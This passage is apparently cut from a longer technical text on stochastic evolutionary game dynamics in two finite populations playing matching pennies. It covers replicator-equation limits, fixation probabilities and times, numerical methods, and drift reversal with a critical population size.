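Under the adjusted equations, the two terms have different denominators, f and g, and no longer cancel. Their sum is

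dH/dt = −4w² x(1 − x) y(1 − y) (2x − 1)² (2y − 1)² / (fg).

This is never positive inside the square, so H is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises along any path and is lowest at the equilibrium. The derivative dH/dt is zero wherever x = 1/2 or y = 1/2, although Traulsen and colleagues state that it is zero only at the equilibrium. Away from the equilibrium, the state crosses these lines without stopping, and H falls again immediately afterwards. Every path that starts inside the square, except at the equilibrium, therefore spirals into (1/2, 1/2).

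The approach to the equilibrium is slow because (2x − 1)²(2y − 1)² is tiny near it. At w = 0.3, one turn around the equilibrium takes about 15 generations. If x initially swings between 0.4 and 0.6, the swings take about 800 generations, or more than 50 turns, to halve in size. Each further halving takes four times as long as the previous one. Demographic noise can easily overcome such a weak pull towards the equilibrium, and in finite populations it pushes H upwards on average.

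The Fermi rule is an intermediate case. Under its equations, H rises and falls within a cycle but returns to the same value, because the equations for x and y conserve another quantity, the integral of tanh(w(2x − 1))/(x(1 − x)) over x plus the same integral over y. The paths are closed curves, slightly different in shape from those of the standard equations.

### Replacing a whole generation at once

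Generations overlap in all these processes, but annual plants, pink salmon and periodical cicadas replace a whole generation at once. The usual model for this is the Wright-Fisher process, in which all N offspring are born in the same step and each carries A with the same probability p.

Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Replicator equations induced by microscopic processes in nonoverlapping population playing bimatrix games*, derive the large-population limit of this process for two populations under two selection rules. The first resembles the Moran process and has p = x fA/f. The second resembles the local update and has p = x + x(1 − x)(fA − fB)/Δfmax, where Δfmax is the largest possible fitness difference. Selection strength cancels in the second rule because it multiplies both fA − fB and Δfmax.

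The next share of A is p plus noise with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). In an infinite population the noise vanishes, which leaves a deterministic map from one generation to the next. This map is a discrete version of the adjusted replicator equation under the fitness-proportional rule and of the standard replicator equation under the other rule. In simulations with 1,000 individuals in each population, the average of 50 runs followed the maps closely. With ten in each, single runs soon left the predicted path and ended with only one strategy in each population.

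The maps behave differently from the differential equations in matching pennies. At w = 0.3, small distances from the mixed equilibrium grow by about 9% per generation under the fitness-proportional map and about 12% under the other map. It follows from the formulas that H rises in every generation under both maps, from every interior state except the equilibrium.

This happens because a standard path curves around the equilibrium, while a map makes one straight jump per generation. A straight jump along the tangent to a closed curve ends outside the curve. Dividing by mean fitness still bends the motion inwards, but too little to compensate. So even in an infinite population, fitness-proportional reproduction leads towards the mixed equilibrium if generations overlap and away from it if they don't.

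### How closely large populations follow the equations

Traulsen and colleagues tested the limit for overlapping generations by simulating their Prisoner's Dilemma in a single population. For a range of population sizes N, they compared the average fraction of defectors over a million runs with the deterministic prediction, at the time when that prediction reaches 50%. The gap between the two and the variance between runs both fell as 1/N, under the Moran rule as well as the local update. The Langevin equations reproduced the simulations very well.

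Because the variance falls as 1/N, a single run typically deviates from the prediction by an amount proportional to 1/√N. The average over many runs is much closer to the prediction because upward and downward deviations mostly cancel. The remaining error arises because the speed of change isn't a linear function of x, and it is proportional to the variance.

Taylor expansions and simulations do not prove that the random process stays close to the deterministic solution in large populations, but a basic theorem does for a fixed time span T. Sandholm attributes it to Thomas Kurtz (1970), to Michel Benaïm and Jörgen Weibull (2003) and to an earlier paper of his own. If the random path and the deterministic solution start from the same state, and the deterministic equation is smooth enough, then for any positive tolerance, the probability that the path stays within that tolerance of the solution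 from time 0 to T approaches 1 as N grows.

In a short period, a large population goes through many steps. Each step changes a share by at most 1/N and has nearly the same probabilities as the others, so by the law of large numbers the total change is close to its expected value.

Sandholm states the theorem for one population, but the argument also works for the pair (x, y). Each step moves the pair by at most 1/N, so the random errors add up to order √(T/N) by time T. The deterministic motion can magnify an early error by a factor of at most e^(LT), where L measures how sharply D₁ and D₂ change with the state. The total deviation is therefore at most of order e^(LT) √(T/N), which goes to zero as N grows for any fixed T. In matching pennies, the argument covers the local update for every allowed w and the Moran rule for w below 1/2. At w = 1/2, the mean fitness of a population where everyone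 loses is zero, so the adjusted equations break down at the corners.

Morandotti and Orlando (2025), in *Replicator Dynamics as the Large Population Limit of a Discrete Moran Process*, prove a different kind of limit. They study one population with any number of strategies and let the selection strength w shrink as the population grows, for example as 1/√N. They measure time in units of N/w steps, so that weak selection has enough time to make a difference. With N = 10,000 and w = 0.01, one unit is a million steps, or 100 generations.

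The proof follows the probability distribution of the strategy shares over time and uses the fact that most of the changes cancel out. Adding up the largest possible change in every step would give a useless bound, because the number of steps per unit of time grows faster than N. In the limit, the shares follow the replicator equation from whatever state they start in. This requires that selection not weaken too fast as N grows. If w falls in proportion to 1/N, chance remains as important as selection however large the population is.

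The resulting equation is the standard one, even though the process is a Moran process. The derivation above keeps w fixed, but here w goes to zero, so mean fitness goes to 1 and dividing by it no longer has any effect. In matching pennies the same scaling would remove the inward spiral, because H would fall at a rate proportional to w in the new unit of time, and w goes to zero. Morandotti and Orlando prove their result for one population only, where dividing by mean fitness doesn't change the final outcome anyway.

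### Letting N grow first, or letting time run first

All these results fix a time span and then let N grow. They don't cover the case where N is fixed and time goes to infinity. The factor e^(LT) in the bound above suggests why, since keeping the bound small over longer times takes enormous populations.

Neutral evolution shows the problem in a single formula. The quantity x(1 − x) is positive while the first population is mixed, and zero once it is fixed. Its average over many runs after t generations is very close to

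x₀(1 − x₀) e^(−2t/N),

where x₀ is the starting share. For any fixed t, the exponential goes to 1 as N grows. The population then keeps its initial mixture, as the deterministic equation dx/dt = 0 predicts. For any fixed N, however, the exponential goes to 0 as t grows, and the population becomes fixed. Both calculations are correct. They answer different questions, one about a large population over a limited time and the other about what finally happens.

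In a population of 100, the average is 98% of its initial value after one generation but only 14% after 100 generations. Which limit describes the process better therefore depends on how t compares with N.

With selection, the two limits sometimes agree and sometimes don't:

| Situation | N grows first, then time runs | Time runs first, then N grows |
|---|---|---|
| One population, A always fitter | A takes over | A takes over |
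| One population, coordination game | The more common strategy wins, relative to a threshold | The same, except at the threshold itself |
| One population, A fitter only when it has less than 60% | A stays at 60% | A takes over |
| Matching pennies, standard equations | The state circles forever | The process ends at a corner |
| Matching pennies, adjusted equations | The state spirals to (1/2, 1/2) | The process ends at a corner |

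In matching pennies, the two limits differ for every mixed starting state. If the populations are the same size and both start evenly mixed, the process ends at each of the four corners with probability 1/4, because rotating the square by 90 degrees leaves the process unchanged.

Sandholm gives another reason why the theorem can't extend to infinite time, which applies to models where players can also choose strategies that nobody is currently using. In these models, the process never gets trapped in one state. It visits every state infinitely often, so it can't stay close to one deterministic path forever.

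The third row of the table comes from *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (Chalub and Souza, 2025), which studies when the Moran process and the replicator equation agree on the long-run outcome. Chalub and Souza consider one population with two types, where selection weakens as N grows, but more slowly than 1/N. They call the two models compatible if starting shares that lead to the same final state of the replicator equation also give A the same fixation probability for large N, and if this probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 for mixed final states.

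The models are compatible when one type is always fitter, and in coordination games. But in two-player games with a stable mixture, they are compatible only if the mixture is exactly half and half.

Suppose A is fitter than B by 0.08 × (0.6 − x), where x is A's share of the population, so that selection pushes x towards 60%. Under the replicator equation, x stays at 60% forever once there. In a population of 1,000, x also stays near 60% for a long time, but eventually one type disappears. Chance has to move x 40 percentage points against selection to eliminate B, and 60 points to eliminate A. The larger move is so much less likely that A survives in about 1,999 cases out of 2,000. As the population size N grows, this probability approaches 1, as it would if A were always fitter. If selection pushed x towards 50% instead, the two moves would be equally large and each type would survive half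 the time.

Chalub and Souza then asked which finite games would agree with a replicator equation whose stable mixture isn't 50% A. These games need more than two players per encounter. Three are enough for a mixture with 40% A, but the number required grows without limit as the mixture approaches 0% or 100% A.

The agreement is also fragile, because it requires that chance be equally likely, on an exponential scale in large populations, to eliminate either type. Even a slight change in payoffs makes these chances unequal on that scale, and then the same type almost always survives.

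## How the chance and time of fixation are calculated

When two finite populations of given sizes play matching pennies, the transition probabilities determine the chance that the game ends at each corner and the expected time it takes to get there. The equations for infinite populations can't predict either.

Fixation happens in two stages because each Moran step changes only one population. A run that starts in the interior reaches an edge, where one population has fixed, before it reaches a corner, where both have. In one of Vieira and Fontanari's simulations with 1,000 senders and 1,000 receivers, the liars died out, and believers then took over among the receivers. In another, the truth tellers died out, and then the believers did.

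### The chance of fixation on an edge

When the second population is fixed and the first is still mixed, payoffs in the first population stay constant. Lim (2020) points this out for investors and trustees in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters*. Selection in the first population can therefore be described by a single number r, the fitness of A divided by that of B.

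Let φᵢ be the probability that A takes over when i members carry it. In one step, i rises with probability T⁺, falls with probability T⁻ or stays the same, so

φᵢ = T⁺φᵢ₊₁ + T⁻φᵢ₋₁ + (1 − T⁺ − T⁻)φᵢ.

The ratio T⁻/T⁺ is 1/r, and rearranging gives

φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = (1/r)(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁).

Each additional A-player therefore raises the chance of fixation by 1/r times as much as the previous one did. The first raises it from 0 to φ₁, the second adds φ₁/r, the third φ₁/r², and so on. After N such increases the chance must be 1:

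φ₁ (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1.

The bracket is a geometric series with sum (1 − 1/r^N)/(1 − 1/r), so

φ₁ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N) and φᵢ = (1 − 1/rⁱ)/(1 − 1/r^N).

If r = 1, all the increases are equal, which gives the neutral probability i/N.

Traulsen and Hauert use the same method to derive a more general formula for a game within one population, where r changes with i. The powers of 1/r then become products of different ratios. Ferreira and Neves (2018) recall in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies* that the geneticist Warren Ewens called the result "unwieldy". With two populations, this problem does not arise on the edges, because r is constant there whatever the game.

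In matching pennies with w = 0.3, the favoured strategy on an edge has fitness 1 and the other 0.4, so r is 2.5 or 0.4. With N = 10, a single favoured mutant takes over with probability

0.6/(1 − 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.60,

and a single disfavoured one with probability

1.5/(2.5¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 0.00016.

A mutant that is 2.5 times as fit as the others in its population thus still disappears 40% of the time, mostly within the first few changes in the number of mutants. A type that starts with more members is much less likely to disappear. For example, if all ten females are fast and six of the ten males are philanderers, the philanderers take over with probability 0.996.

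Other update rules change only r. At w = 0.3, r is 1.86 under the local update and 1.82 under the Fermi rule, so the favoured mutant succeeds with probability 0.46 and 0.45 respectively. Under the rule of Vieira and Fontanari, in which nobody copies a player who earns less, the favoured strategy on an edge always wins.

### Weak selection on an edge

When w is small, r is close to 1 + wΔ, where Δ is the payoff of A minus that of B. Expanding the formula to first order in w gives

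φ₁ ≈ 1/N + wΔ(N − 1)/(2N), and for i carriers φᵢ ≈ i/N + wΔ i(N − i)/(2N).

The first term is the neutral probability, and the second is largest when the population is evenly mixed. Lim multiplies φ₁ by N to compare it with its neutral value of 1/N. For large N, the resulting ratio is 1 + wNΔ/2. It depends on population size and selection strength only through their product, so doubling N has the same effect on it as doubling w.

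The approximation is valid only when wNΔ is small. In matching pennies with N = 10 and w = 0.01, it gives 0.109 for the favoured mutant and 0.091 for the disfavoured one, close to the exact values of 0.1093 and 0.0912. At w = 0.3, it gives 0.37 for the favoured mutant, where the exact value is 0.60, and an impossible −0.17 for the disfavoured one.

### The time spent on an edge

The time along an edge also has an exact formula. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring derived the average time a single mutant takes to take over a population, counting only the runs in which it succeeds. Under neutral evolution this is N(N − 1) steps, or 90 for N = 10. In the two-population process, half of all steps fall in the population that is already fixed and change nothing, so the average becomes 180 steps, or nine generations.

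The number of neutral mutants changes most often at intermediate values, as *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) notes. With N = 10, a step within the mixed population changes this number with probability 0.18 when there is one mutant and 0.5 when there are five. A mutant type that reaches fixation still spends the same average time at every number from one to nine, because it passes through the middle numbers more often.

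With selection, the formula of Antal and Scheuring gives an average fixation time of 104 steps, or about five generations, for the favoured mutant in matching pennies with N = 10 and w = 0.3. It gives exactly the same time for the disfavoured mutant. When all females are fast, the strategy of a lone faithful male among nine philanderers reaches fixation only about once in 6,400 cases, but when it does, it takes as long on average as philandering would from a single male.

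Reversing the part of any successful philanderer path between one philanderer and nine gives a path on which faithful males take over. Whatever detours the original path made, it crossed each gap between neighbouring numbers of philanderers exactly once more upwards than downwards, so reversing it divides its probability by a factor that is the same for every path. The disfavoured strategy's successful paths are therefore all rarer by that factor, but their relative frequencies, and so their lengths, are the same.

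### The equations for the interior

In the interior both populations are mixed, and the fitnesses in each depend on the other. Let P(i, j) be the probability that the process ends at one particular corner, say (N, N), from the state (i, j). Averaging over the next step gives

P(i, j) = T₁⁺ P(i+1, j) + T₁⁻ P(i−1, j) + T₂⁺ P(i, j+1) + T₂⁻ P(i, j−1) + (1 − T₁⁺ − T₁⁻ − T₂⁺ − T₂⁻) P(i, j),

with all four transition probabilities taken at (i, j). There is one such equation for each of the (N − 1)² interior states.

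The remaining values of P are those on the edges. The process can't reach (N, N) once either population has lost A, so P is zero wherever i = 0 or j = 0. Where i = N, the edge formula for A in the second population gives P, with fitnesses calculated against an opponent who plays A. Where j = N, the same formula applies to the first population.

The fixation probabilities for the other three corners satisfy the same interior equations with different edge values. The four probabilities add up to 1, so solving for three of them is enough.

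Dividing by the probability of any change shows that P at each interior state is a weighted average of P at its four neighbours. Ferreira and Neves use this property to prove that the equations for three strategies in one population have exactly one solution, and their argument also works here. An average lies between the largest and smallest values that go into it, so the largest and smallest values of P lie on the edges. If there were two solutions, their difference would also be an average of its neighbours and would be zero on every edge, so it would be zero everywhere.

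The problem can be compared to the Laplace equation, which describes the steady temperature in a metal plate whose edges are held at fixed temperatures. Each of the four corners has its own pattern of edge temperatures, and selection corresponds to heat flowing more easily in some directions than in others.

The mean time t(i, j) until both populations are fixed satisfies a similar equation:

t(i, j) = 1 + T₁⁺ t(i+1, j) + T₁⁻ t(i−1, j) + T₂⁺ t(i, j+1) + T₂⁻ t(i, j−1) + (1 − T₁⁺ − T₁⁻ − T₂⁺ − T₂⁻) t(i, j).

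The 1 counts the current step. At the corners t is zero, but on the edges it isn't, because one population is still mixed there. The simplest approach is to treat the edge states as unknowns too. For N = 10 this gives 117 unknowns, compared with 81 for the corner probabilities.

Vieira and Fontanari calculate the mean time to reach a particular corner, counting only the runs that end there, in two steps. They first solve for P, the probability of reaching that corner. They then solve for the product of P and the conditional time, which satisfies the same equation as the unconditional time but with P in place of the 1, and divide by P.

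These equations assume that the corners are the only states the process can't leave, which isn't true of every update rule. In matching pennies, everybody earns the same average payoff at x = y = 1/2, so copying stops there if individuals compare average payoffs and copy only those who earn more. As *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift* (2010) notes, this mixed equilibrium is then a fifth state that the process can't leave, provided N is even so that the grid contains it.

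### Why two dimensions are harder than one

On an edge, each equation links only two differences, φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ and φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁, so each difference determines the next. All the differences along the edge must add up to 1, which gives the first one. In the interior, each equation links four differences, two in each direction. Knowing one doesn't determine any of the others, so all the equations have to be solved together.

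A walk on a line also has to pass through every state between its start and its end, but on a square it can take many routes and go round in circles, which makes it harder to simplify the calculation. By Kolmogorov's criterion, a process looks the same forwards and backwards in time if every closed loop of states is equally likely in both directions. This always holds on a line, since the only way back is over the same steps, and the equal times of Antal and Scheuring depend on it. *Quasistationarity and extinction for population processes* (2024) uses weaker forms of the criterion to approximate large populations.

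In matching pennies, a loop of states can be more likely in one direction than in the other. With ten males, ten females and w = 0.3, starting from five philanderers and five fast females, the loop that adds a fast female, adds a philanderer, loses a fast female and then loses a philanderer is 1.46 times as likely as its reverse. Balanced loops would give a simple formula for the time a process with mutation spends in each state, but they wouldn't be enough to give one for the probability of reaching each corner.

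One exception is the game with a dominant strategy, where players in the first population earn 1 with A and 0 with B against any opponent. The fitnesses of A and B in that population never change, so the edge formula gives the chance that A fixes there from any starting state, even when the second population is mixed.

Where fitness varies, the edge formula can still give bounds. Ferreira and Neves obtained upper and lower bounds for three strategies by comparing the process with simpler ones on a line. The same idea works for two populations, using the best and worst possible opponents. In matching pennies with N = 10, w = 0.3 and five A-players in the first population, the bounds on the chance that A takes over there are 1% and 99%, too wide to be of much help. The bounds are tighter in games where the other population has little influence on r.

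### Neutral and nearly neutral evolution

If w = 0, the two populations don't affect each other, and the probability that both fix A is the product of the separate probabilities:

| Final state | (N, N) | (N, 0) | (0, N) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | xy | x(1 − y) | (1 − x)y | (1 − x)(1 − y) |

Under neutral evolution, the chance that philanderers and fast females both reach fixation is xy, the product of their starting fractions. Since i is as likely to rise as to fall, the average of xy over the next step is still xy, and on the edges the product reduces to x, y or zero. With six philanderers among ten males and seven fast females among ten, the process ends with only philanderers and fast females 42% of the time.

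The mean fixation time has no such simple form, even without selection, because the two populations then evolve independently and the system reaches fixation only when the slower one does.

Sekiguchi and Ohtsuki (2015), in *Fixation Probabilities of Strategies for Bimatrix Games in Finite Populations*, derived a closed formula for the probability that the Moran process reaches a given corner from any starting state under weak selection. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, note that the analytical formula for two populations is valid only when selection is weak. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2021) gives a first-order expansion for any starting state in a much wider class of models.

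The first-order result for (N, N) is fairly compact. Let Δ₁(y) be the payoff advantage of A over B in the first population when a share y of its opponents play A, and Δ₂(x) the same for the second. Then

P ≈ xy + (wN/2) xy [(1 − x) Δ₁((1 + y)/2) + (1 − y) Δ₂((1 + x)/2)].

We can derive the formula by writing P as xy plus w times a correction and dropping all terms with w². The neutral equations then determine the correction, and a polynomial in x and y solves them. At y = 1 the formula reduces to the weak-selection expansion on the edge.

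The calculation uses the payoff advantages at (1 + y)/2 and (1 + x)/2, not at the current shares y and x. If the second population ends up with only A, its share of A moves from y to 1, so the relevant value is the midpoint. In matching pennies, this can reverse the sign of the payoff advantage. With y = 0.4, A is currently the worse strategy in the first population, but at the midpoint of 0.7 it is the better one.

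### Two small games worked by hand

The smallest interesting case has two members in each population. As an example, the populations play a coordination game in which both players earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, with w = 0.5. They start from (1, 1), where each population has one A-player and one B-player.

Everyone earns 0.5 on average, so every fitness is 0.75 and the four possible moves are equally likely, with probability 1/8 each per step. The next change therefore leads to (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 1) or (1, 0) with probability 1/4 each, all of which are on edges.

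At (2, 1), everybody in the first population plays A. In the second, the A-player has fitness 1 and the B-player 0.5, so r = 2. By the edge formula, the process ends at (2, 2) with probability (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/4) = 2/3 and at (2, 0) with probability 1/3. At each of the other three edge states, the strategy that matches the other population's also reaches fixation with probability 2/3.

The process can reach the corner (2, 2) through (2, 1) or (1, 2), so that corner's probability is 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/3. The corner (0, 0) has probability 1/3 by the same sum. The mismatched corners (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have probability 1/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/6. Without selection, each corner would have probability 1/4.

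The mean time to fixation is 6 steps. The process leaves (1, 1) with probability 1/2 per step, which takes 2 steps on average. It then leaves an edge state with probability 1/4 per step, which takes another 4 steps on average.

With N = 2, there is only one interior state, so there are no simultaneous equations to solve. With N = 3, there are four interior states, and each leads to two of the others. In matching pennies with w = 0.3, starting with one A-player among three in each population, the next change takes the process to an edge about half the time and otherwise to another interior state. Rotating the square of states turns any interior state into any other, so there are only four unknowns, the chances of ending at each corner. The table compares the exact solution with the two approximations.

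| Final state | Neutral | First order in w | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(0, 0)** | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.408 |
| **(0, 3)** | 0.222 | 0.289 | 0.322 |
| **(3, 3)** | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.126 |
| **(3, 0)** | 0.222 | 0.156 | 0.144 |

Selection shifts probability clockwise, from (3, 0) and (0, 0) towards (0, 3) and (3, 3). The first-order formula accounts for most of this shift, even though wN is 0.9, which is not small. On average the process spends 4.5 steps in the interior and 8.7 on an edge, so about two thirds of the time passes after one population is fixed.

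### Solving the equations by computer

For larger populations, a computer solves the equations. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the population size, and the number of entries in a full table of coefficients grows with the fourth power. But each equation involves at most five states, so nearly all the coefficients are zero.

| Members of each population | Unknowns for one corner | Entries in the full table | Nonzero entries, at most |
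|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 6,561 | 405 |
| 100 | 9,801 | 96 million | 49,005 |
| 1,000 | 998,001 | 996 billion | 5 million |

*Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares exact formulas, linear equations and simulation for two strategies in one population. In that case each state has only two neighbours, so solvers that skip the zero coefficients take time proportional to N. With two populations, the states form a square grid. If they are numbered row by row, a state's neighbours in one direction are N − 1 places away. A solver for banded matrices then needs on the order of N⁴ operations, about 100 million for N = 100 and a trillion for N = 1,000.

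The equations give the answer for every starting state at once. *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift* uses this kind of information to map matching pennies, colouring each state by the corner where the process will most likely end.

Vieira and Fontanari solve their equations by iteration. They start with a random guess for every interior state and repeatedly replace each value with the weighted average of its neighbours until the values stop changing. For 50 players in each role, the probabilities are indistinguishable from those in their simulations, but they warn that numerical errors become unmanageable as N increases.

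They also report that the iteration diverges if they keep the probability of no change in the equation. That is puzzling, because this version also replaces each value with an average, which can't leave the range between 0 and 1. In theory it should converge too, but more slowly.

Iteration needs roughly as many rounds as the process needs changes to reach an edge, which can be a very large number. A program that stops when the values seem to have settled may therefore be far from the solution. For example, if each round removes only a thousandth of the remaining error, a change of 0.000001 in the last round means an error of about 0.001 remains.

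Solving the equations directly avoids this problem, but rounding errors remain. In the worst case they grow in proportion to the longest mean fixation time in steps. Ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so if that time is 10 billion steps, only six digits may be correct. This matters for matching pennies under the Moran rule, where fixation times grow exponentially with N.

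The exact formulas on a line can overflow or lose precision in floating-point arithmetic. Hindersin and colleagues give an example with 20 individuals and very strong selection in which a single ratio T⁻/T⁺ is about 10⁸⁴. The largest ordinary floating-point number is about 10³⁰⁸, so the product of four such ratios overflows. On the edges of matching pennies with w = 0.3, 2.5^N exceeds this limit from N = 775. When r is extremely close to 1, the numerator and denominator of the edge formula are tiny differences between nearly equal numbers, so the weak-selection expansion is more accurate.

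### When to simulate instead

Simulation needs almost no memory and works for any update rule, but it takes many runs. Most steps in a run change nothing, especially near the end. With 100 members in each population and w = 0.3, about 98% of steps change nothing when there is a single favoured mutant on an edge. Hindersin and colleagues skip these steps by drawing the length of the wait from its probability distribution and then choosing which change occurs. With two populations, there are four possible changes to choose from instead of two.

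The number of simulation runs needed depends on the precision required. Hindersin and colleagues give a rule based on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. Suppose the first 100 runs suggest a fixation probability of 0.2, and the estimate should be within 0.1 of the true value at least 99% of the time. The rule then requires 1,600 runs. They rightly call it very conservative, since the usual normal approximation gives about 110.

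Rare outcomes take many more runs to estimate. Getting a standard error of 10% on the disfavoured mutant's fixation probability of 0.00016 would take about 640,000 runs, while the edge formula gives the probability immediately. Rare outcomes also make conditional times hard to estimate. In the simulations of Vieira and Fontanari, these times fluctuate strongly for corners that few runs reach, while the solutions of the equations are smooth.

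Hindersin and colleagues recommend using more than one method. For two populations, it makes sense to solve the equations for small populations, check the simulation against the solutions, and then simulate larger populations. But when selection keeps pushing the process back towards the middle of the square, a single run can take too long to simulate, and the calculation has to rely on approximations for large N.

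## How population size reverses the drift in matching pennies

The exact probability and time of fixation get harder to calculate as populations grow. It is much easier to calculate whether a single step tends to move matching pennies towards or away from its mixed equilibrium. The measure of distance is again H = −x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which is lowest at the equilibrium. The state tends to move towards the edges, where strategies disappear, if H rises on average, and towards the equilibrium if H falls.

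In 2005 Traulsen and colleagues found in simulations that, under the Moran rule, H rises on average in small populations and falls in large ones. Claussen derived the effect mathematically two years later and called it drift reversal. "Drift" here means the expected change in H. In genetics, as *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift* points out, the word usually means random drift, which this field calls demographic noise.

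### The expected change in one step

When the first population gains or loses an A-player, x changes by 1/N and H changes by

y(1 − y) × [±(2x − 1)/N + 1/N²],

with the plus sign for a gain and the minus sign for a loss. The second population's changes follow the same formula with x and y swapped. Here are the four possible changes for ten males and ten females, with six philanderers, seven fast females and w = 0.3 under the Moran rule:

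| Next change | Probability | Change in H |
|---|---|---|
| One more philanderer | 0.136 | +0.0063 |
| One fewer philanderer | 0.096 | −0.0021 |
| One more fast female | 0.099 | +0.0120 |
| One fewer fast female | 0.118 | −0.0072 |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding up gives +0.001, so from this state H rises slightly on average.

The term 1/N² is positive for both gains and losses, which is why chance pushes H upwards. The product x(1 − x) is a curve that peaks at x = 1/2, so a random step up or down lowers it on average. For example, with N = 10 and x = 1/2, either step lowers it from 0.25 to 0.24.

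In general, the first population gains an A-player with probability Φ₁⁺ x(1 − x) and loses one with probability Φ₁⁻ x(1 − x), and likewise for the second population. The expected change in H from the state (x, y) is then x(1 − x)y(1 − y) times the sum of two parts:

- selection: (1/N) × [(2x − 1)(Φ₁⁺ − Φ₁⁻) + (2y − 1)(Φ₂⁺ − Φ₂⁻)]
- chance: (1/N²) × [Φ₁⁺ + Φ₁⁻ + Φ₂⁺ + Φ₂⁻]

The average drift of H, written ⟨ΔH⟩, is the unweighted mean of this expected change over all interior states. In large populations, the mean becomes an integral over the unit square.

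Under neutral evolution every Φ is 1/2, so the selection part is zero and the chance part is 2/N². The integral of x(1 − x) from 0 to 1 is 1/6, which gives

⟨ΔH⟩ = (2/N²) × (1/6) × (1/6) = 1/(18N²).

Summing over the grid points exactly gives (N + 1)²/(18N⁴) instead, which is 2% larger for N = 100 and 21% larger for N = 10. The average drift is positive at every population size and shrinks as N grows.

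Under the local update, Φ₁⁺ − Φ₁⁻ = w(2y − 1) and Φ₂⁺ − Φ₂⁻ = −w(2x − 1). The selection part of the expected change in H contains (2x − 1) × w(2y − 1) − (2y − 1) × w(2x − 1), which is zero. The sums Φ₁⁺ + Φ₁⁻ and Φ₂⁺ + Φ₂⁻ both equal 1, as in neutral evolution. At every state, the expected change in H is therefore the same as under neutral evolution.

### Pairwise comparison never reverses the drift

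Under the Fermi rule, Φ₁⁺ − Φ₁⁻ is tanh(w(2y − 1)), so the two contributions to the selection part no longer cancel at each state, but they still cancel on average. By Claussen's theorem, they do so for every pairwise comparison rule in which Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ is an infinitely differentiable function of the payoff difference. In matching pennies, the average drift of H under any such rule is 1/(18N²), however strong selection is.

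To see why, let F be the function that turns a payoff difference into Φ⁺ − Φ⁻. Relabelling A as B reverses the sign of both, so F(−z) = −F(z). The payoff difference is 2(2y − 1) in the first population and −2(2x − 1) in the second, so the bracket in the selection part is

(2x − 1) F(2(2y − 1)) − (2y − 1) F(2(2x − 1)).

Swapping x and y reverses the sign of this expression but leaves the factor x(1 − x)y(1 − y) unchanged, so the contributions of (x, y) and (y, x) cancel in the average. Claussen shows this term by term in a Taylor series, which is why the theorem assumes smoothness. Pairing the states gives the same result without that assumption.

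With w = 0.3, for example, the Fermi rule's selection part is negative at x = 0.6 and y = 0.7, and positive by the same amount at x = 0.7 and y = 0.6. The effect is so small that it outweighs chance at the first state, and H falls there on average, only in populations above about 23,000.

The value 1/(18N²) also requires that Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ add up to 1, a condition that the theorem doesn't state. The local update and the Fermi rule satisfy it. It fails if individuals copy only those who earn more, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, because most comparisons then lead to no change. If that probability is w times the payoff difference divided by the maximum difference, the average drift in matching pennies is w/(48N²). The drift is still always outward.

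The theorem is also weaker evidence about the process than it first appears. Under a pairwise rule, selection in the first population depends on y but not on x. If y is above 1/2, philanderers spread equally strongly at x = 0.6 and x = 0.4, which raises H in the first case and lowers it in the second. These two changes in H cancel without any contribution from the second population.

⟨ΔH⟩ is therefore 1/(18N²) under the local update and the Fermi rule in every bimatrix game, including coordination games, where selection drives both populations towards a corner. So a neutral average drift doesn't imply that the process behaves like neutral evolution.

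The comparison is better justified in matching pennies, because the local update matches neutral evolution at every state and, under the Fermi rule's deterministic equations, H returns to its starting value after each cycle.

### The Moran rule and the critical population size

Under the Moran rule, the mean payoffs, m = (2x − 1)(2y − 1) in the first population and −m in the second, also matter, through the mean fitnesses f = 1 − w + wm and g = 1 − w − wm. The payoffs of A and B add up to zero in each population, which gives

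- Φ₁⁺ − Φ₁⁻ = w(2y − 1)/f and Φ₁⁺ + Φ₁⁻ = (1 − w)/f
- Φ₂⁺ − Φ₂⁻ = −w(2x − 1)/g and Φ₂⁺ + Φ₂⁻ = (1 − w)/g

The selection part is now (wm/N) × (1/f − 1/g), which equals −2w²m²/(fgN). It is negative unless x or y is exactly 1/2. The chance part is 2(1 − w)²/(fgN²). Together they make the expected change in H

[2x(1 − x)y(1 − y)/(fg)] × [(1 − w)²/N² − w²m²/N].

When w is small, f, g and 1 − w are all close to 1. The chance part then gives 1/(18N²) again. The selection part requires the integral of x(1 − x)(2x − 1)², which is 1/30, and the same integral for y. The result is

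⟨ΔH⟩ ≈ −2w²/(900N) + 1/(18N²).

The first term pulls H towards the equilibrium and the second pushes it outwards. Because the second shrinks faster as N grows, the sign changes once, at the critical population size

N_c = 25/w².

The critical size is about 278 for w = 0.3 and 2,500 for w = 0.1. Halving the selection strength w makes it four times as large.

The formula replaces 1 − w by 1, which is already a poor approximation at w = 0.3. Keeping (1 − w)² and neglecting only the small term w²m² in fg gives N_c = 25(1 − w)²/w². Solving the full integral numerically gives slightly smaller values still:

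| w | 25/w² | 25(1 − w)²/w² | Full integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 2,025 | 2,021 |
| 0.2 | 625 | 400 | 396 |
| 0.3 | 278 | 136 | 132 |
| 0.4 | 156 | 56 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 20 |

At w = 0.3 the average drift turns inward at about 132 individuals per population, less than half the number from the simple formula. Claussen says the formula relies on weak selection.

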